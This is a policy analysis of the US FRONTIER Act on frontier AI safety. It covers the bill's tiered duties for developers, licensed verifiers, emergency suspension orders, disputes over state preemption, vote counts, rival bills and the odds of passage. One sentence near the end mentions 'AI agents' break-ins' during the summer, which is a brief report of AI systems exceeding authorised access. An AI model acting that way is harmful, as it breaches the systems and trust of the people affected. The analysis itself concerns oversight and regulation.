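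As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up instead, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills on research and related subjects went through the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The act is a revised part of the June draft, as the sponsors say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

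The revision narrowed preemption from everything about model development to outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The change won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had described the draft as "net-negative as written" but the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill.

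### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and adds duties as developers get larger. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
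|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; pay for an annual compliance audit; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

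The annual audit checks whether a company kept the promises in its framework. An independent verification organization judges whether those promises are adequate. That goes beyond the state laws, under which a company can pass the audit by keeping weak promises. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the federal minimums and license the verification organizations.

The verifier's standard is loose, however. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expects AI to cure many diseases could approve a model with a sizable chance of causing a disaster. The developer also chooses its verifier, and competition could reward lenient verifiers as easily as the fast, competent ones King expects it to reward. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but lawsuits would do little more to deter leniency,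 because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes except for death or serious injury that they cause through willful misconduct.

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Like the state laws, they should cause little effective delay unless a verifier's demands hold up a launch.

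The exception is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the Secretary could stop a model for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. That is about seven times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown in June, and an order could also stop research. But each order would apply to only one developer, so its American competitors could carry on, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

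The Act would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of power the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, so the clause might not end improvised shutdowns.

King points out two gaps. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the verifier. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law would miss those models, as it might already miss Moonshot's Kimi K3.

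A third weakness is that the framework and audit duties start a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2027, the duties would start in the summer of 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. That forecast is aggressive and may well be wrong, but a law meant for a fast takeoff needs to take effect in less than a year.

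### Trahan's rewrite

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on the three subjects it covers. King takes this to mean future state laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and names those of California, New York and Illinois, which already exist. Courts might have to decide which reading is correct. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that backs the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Without such a provision, developers could go a year with neither state nor federal duties in these areas.

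On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that changes the clause so that it would override state laws only if they protect the public less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

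The floor would ease the fear that federal law might weaken state protections, but companies could still face 50 sets of rules, which is what industry most wanted to avoid. There could also be disputes over which rules are "more protective," for example when a state demands incident reports sooner but audits less often. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would then lose its most prominent Republican at a time when it needs Republican votes.

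### Counting the votes

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, where three seats were undecided at the start of December. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
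| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If the president is willing to sign, a bill needs only four Republican senators. If he isn't, it needs about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators to vote against him. Democratic leaders can lose 41 of their own members in the House, but in the Senate, another Republican has to replace each Democrat who defects.

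Trump's position therefore determines which threshold applies and affects how hard it is to find the first four Republicans. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes of his first term, on a defense bill he had rejected partly because it left internet platforms' liability shield in place. That override is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach frontier rules to a defense bill. But lawmakers badly wanted the rest of that bill, and few Republicans would have the same reason to defy him over a separate AI law.

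It is hard to judge whether Trump would sign one. According to National Law Review, the administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and Trump's speeches are consistent with that. But his officials restricted two companies' models in June. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in July they were considering an independent body to vet models with help from industry. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages police themselves under government supervision. An administration that likes this idea could accept licensed verifiers. It might also like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which Trump's own Commerce Secretary would hold.

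Both sides of this argument cite China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, backed the June draft because she didn't want the country to "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. For her, fear of falling behind China is a reason to pass a federal safety law, provided it replaces state laws. Trahan's rewrite removes that reason because it makes the federal law a floor, which states could exceed with their own laws.

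### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act will also have to compete for attention with several other proposals from members of the outgoing Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed by January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do | Likely effect on the pace of American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer, Democrat | Have NIST, the federal standards agency, write security standards for using AI agents | Almost none |
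| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Make developers able to shut systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order it in certain catastrophes | Small unless the government uses it |
| Secure AI Development Act | Mark Warner, Democrat | Set up testing before release and voluntary incident reports | Depends on how long tests take |
| Maria Cantwell's framework | Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Require enforceable standards, audits before release and incident reports | Moderate if audits delay releases |
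| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna, Democrat | Ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place | Large |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent | Pause advanced development, then require approval; ban superintelligence | Very large |

Gottheimer and Lieu each have a Republican partner on their bills. Cantwell's framework matters because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which could write it into a bill. Congress could also combine the proposals, since a company could both have a working off switch and submit to audits.

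Democrats will have to agree on a bill and on which committee will handle it. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, wouldn't rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills but can't send them to the floor.

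The proposals with the best chance of passing are mostly those least open to the objection that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. Reporting rules and agent standards can attract Republicans, whereas a pause would almost certainly need a two-thirds majority to override a Trump veto. So for the next two years, much of the argument about China concerns bills that are very unlikely to become law.

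### What people expect

Numerical forecasts with a deadline and clear terms are hard to find for a binding federal law on frontier models. The terms matter because a prediction market on whether Congress will "regulate AI" could resolve as yes on the basis of a chip export clause in a defense bill or a law that only blocked state rules. A useful question would be whether a statute requiring safety measures from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will be in force by a given date.

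Lawmakers and lawyers have offered less precise predictions. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called a broader AI bill impossible before the midterms and probably also in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Kennedy was promoting his own narrower bill, for an off switch that companies would control. Obernolte was more hopeful the next day. He wanted a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said a combined package could be eligible for a floor vote in December. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill instead.

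National Law Review expects Democrats to begin with hearings and targeted measures, and doubts that comprehensive legislation will pass before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. Jones Walker also thinks Congress is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's agreement. Law firms have some incentive to tell clients to keep preparing for state laws, but the vote count and the small number of AI bills Congress has passed support their forecasts.

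A law on reporting and audits is possible before Trump leaves office in January 2029, but on this evidence it is less likely than not. A pause in that time would take a political upheaval. An accident could change both estimates, but Congress hadn't passed a frontier law by December 2026, even after AI agents' break-ins that summer. Passing one would take either something much worse or a different Congress, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

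### Why the odds are a crux

If federal action is unlikely, the case for saving the U.S. lead for a later, stricter rule is weaker, and modest rules today look better by comparison. Someone who expects a serious accident to prompt Congress to act should put more weight on having a good bill ready.

The odds of federal action also affect where advocates should work. States have become more promising since November. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. State lawmakers move faster than Congress, which is why Fiefia objects to even a temporary freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate reported by Keith.

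State laws can also lead to federal ones. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of car emissions. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and the car industry argued that neither other states nor the federal government needed to follow. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry asked for a national standard. Congress authorized one in 1965. Two years later it overrode state rules but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that federal action is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state laws more than a single federal one.

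That fear may still be too weak in frontier AI because the three state laws are so similar. Conflicting demands from a few states would increase the pressure for a federal law, but developers would have to deal with them in the meantime.

States, however, have no access to classified tests and can't control exports or negotiate with China. Federal pressure can also push them to weaken their laws. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. Fiefia himself wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control over subjects such as fraud and children's safety.

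Federal agencies offer a third route, and Congress can influence them without passing a frontier law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. From January, Democratic committee chairs can back such requests with subpoenas, which Trump can't veto. Congress can also fund technical staff at CAISI through spending bills that the president needs. But hearings don't oblige a company to change its models, and a future administration can abandon voluntary tests.

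### The risk of a weak federal law

Some safety advocates would rather Congress pass no AI law than a weak one, because a weak federal law could override stronger state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling."

This has happened with other technologies. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and set a far weaker standard. But many experts thought Vermont's labels would only confuse people, so the case doesn't show that Congress would weaken a rule with better evidence behind it. With nutrition labels, Congress wrote strict national rules and let states enforce but not change them.

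As written, even the original FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws it would displace, but much would depend on the Commerce Department, which would set the minimum requirements, license the verifiers and decide whether to issue emergency orders. An administration hostile to regulation could do all of this badly. State attorneys general could still sue over violations of the federal law, but states couldn't make its standards stricter. Trahan's rewrite would make the federal standards a floor, so states could set stricter ones if the federal government did too little. That is the best argument for her rewrite, even though the change makes the bill harder to pass.

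A draft from Anthropic shows how bargaining could weaken a law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is bound by an order as soon as it receives it and can challenge it afterward. That difference could matter more than any other between the two bills in a fast-moving emergency.

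Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. There is a fair case for requiring a court's approval, given how abruptly the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June. A bill that large developers support might also win the Republican votes that a stricter one can't. But in June Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and its own bill would make it much harder to block a model. If the developer that asks most loudly for regulation writes a bill like this, advocates have reason to expect companies that want less regulation to push for an even weaker one.

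How much this risk should worry them depends on what the states would do otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that today's state laws provide 1 point of safety, a strong federal law would provide 4, and a weak one that overrides the states would provide 0.5. A federal law is then worth pursuing unless it has more than an 86% chance of turning out weak. If the states would reach 2 points on their own, the limit falls to 57%. The chance that Congress passes any law doesn't affect these limits, but it does affect how much a campaign for one is likely to achieve. With the first set of figures, a campaign that raises the chance of a strong law by two percentage points gains an expected 0.06 points, and a small improvement to state laws could easily add more.
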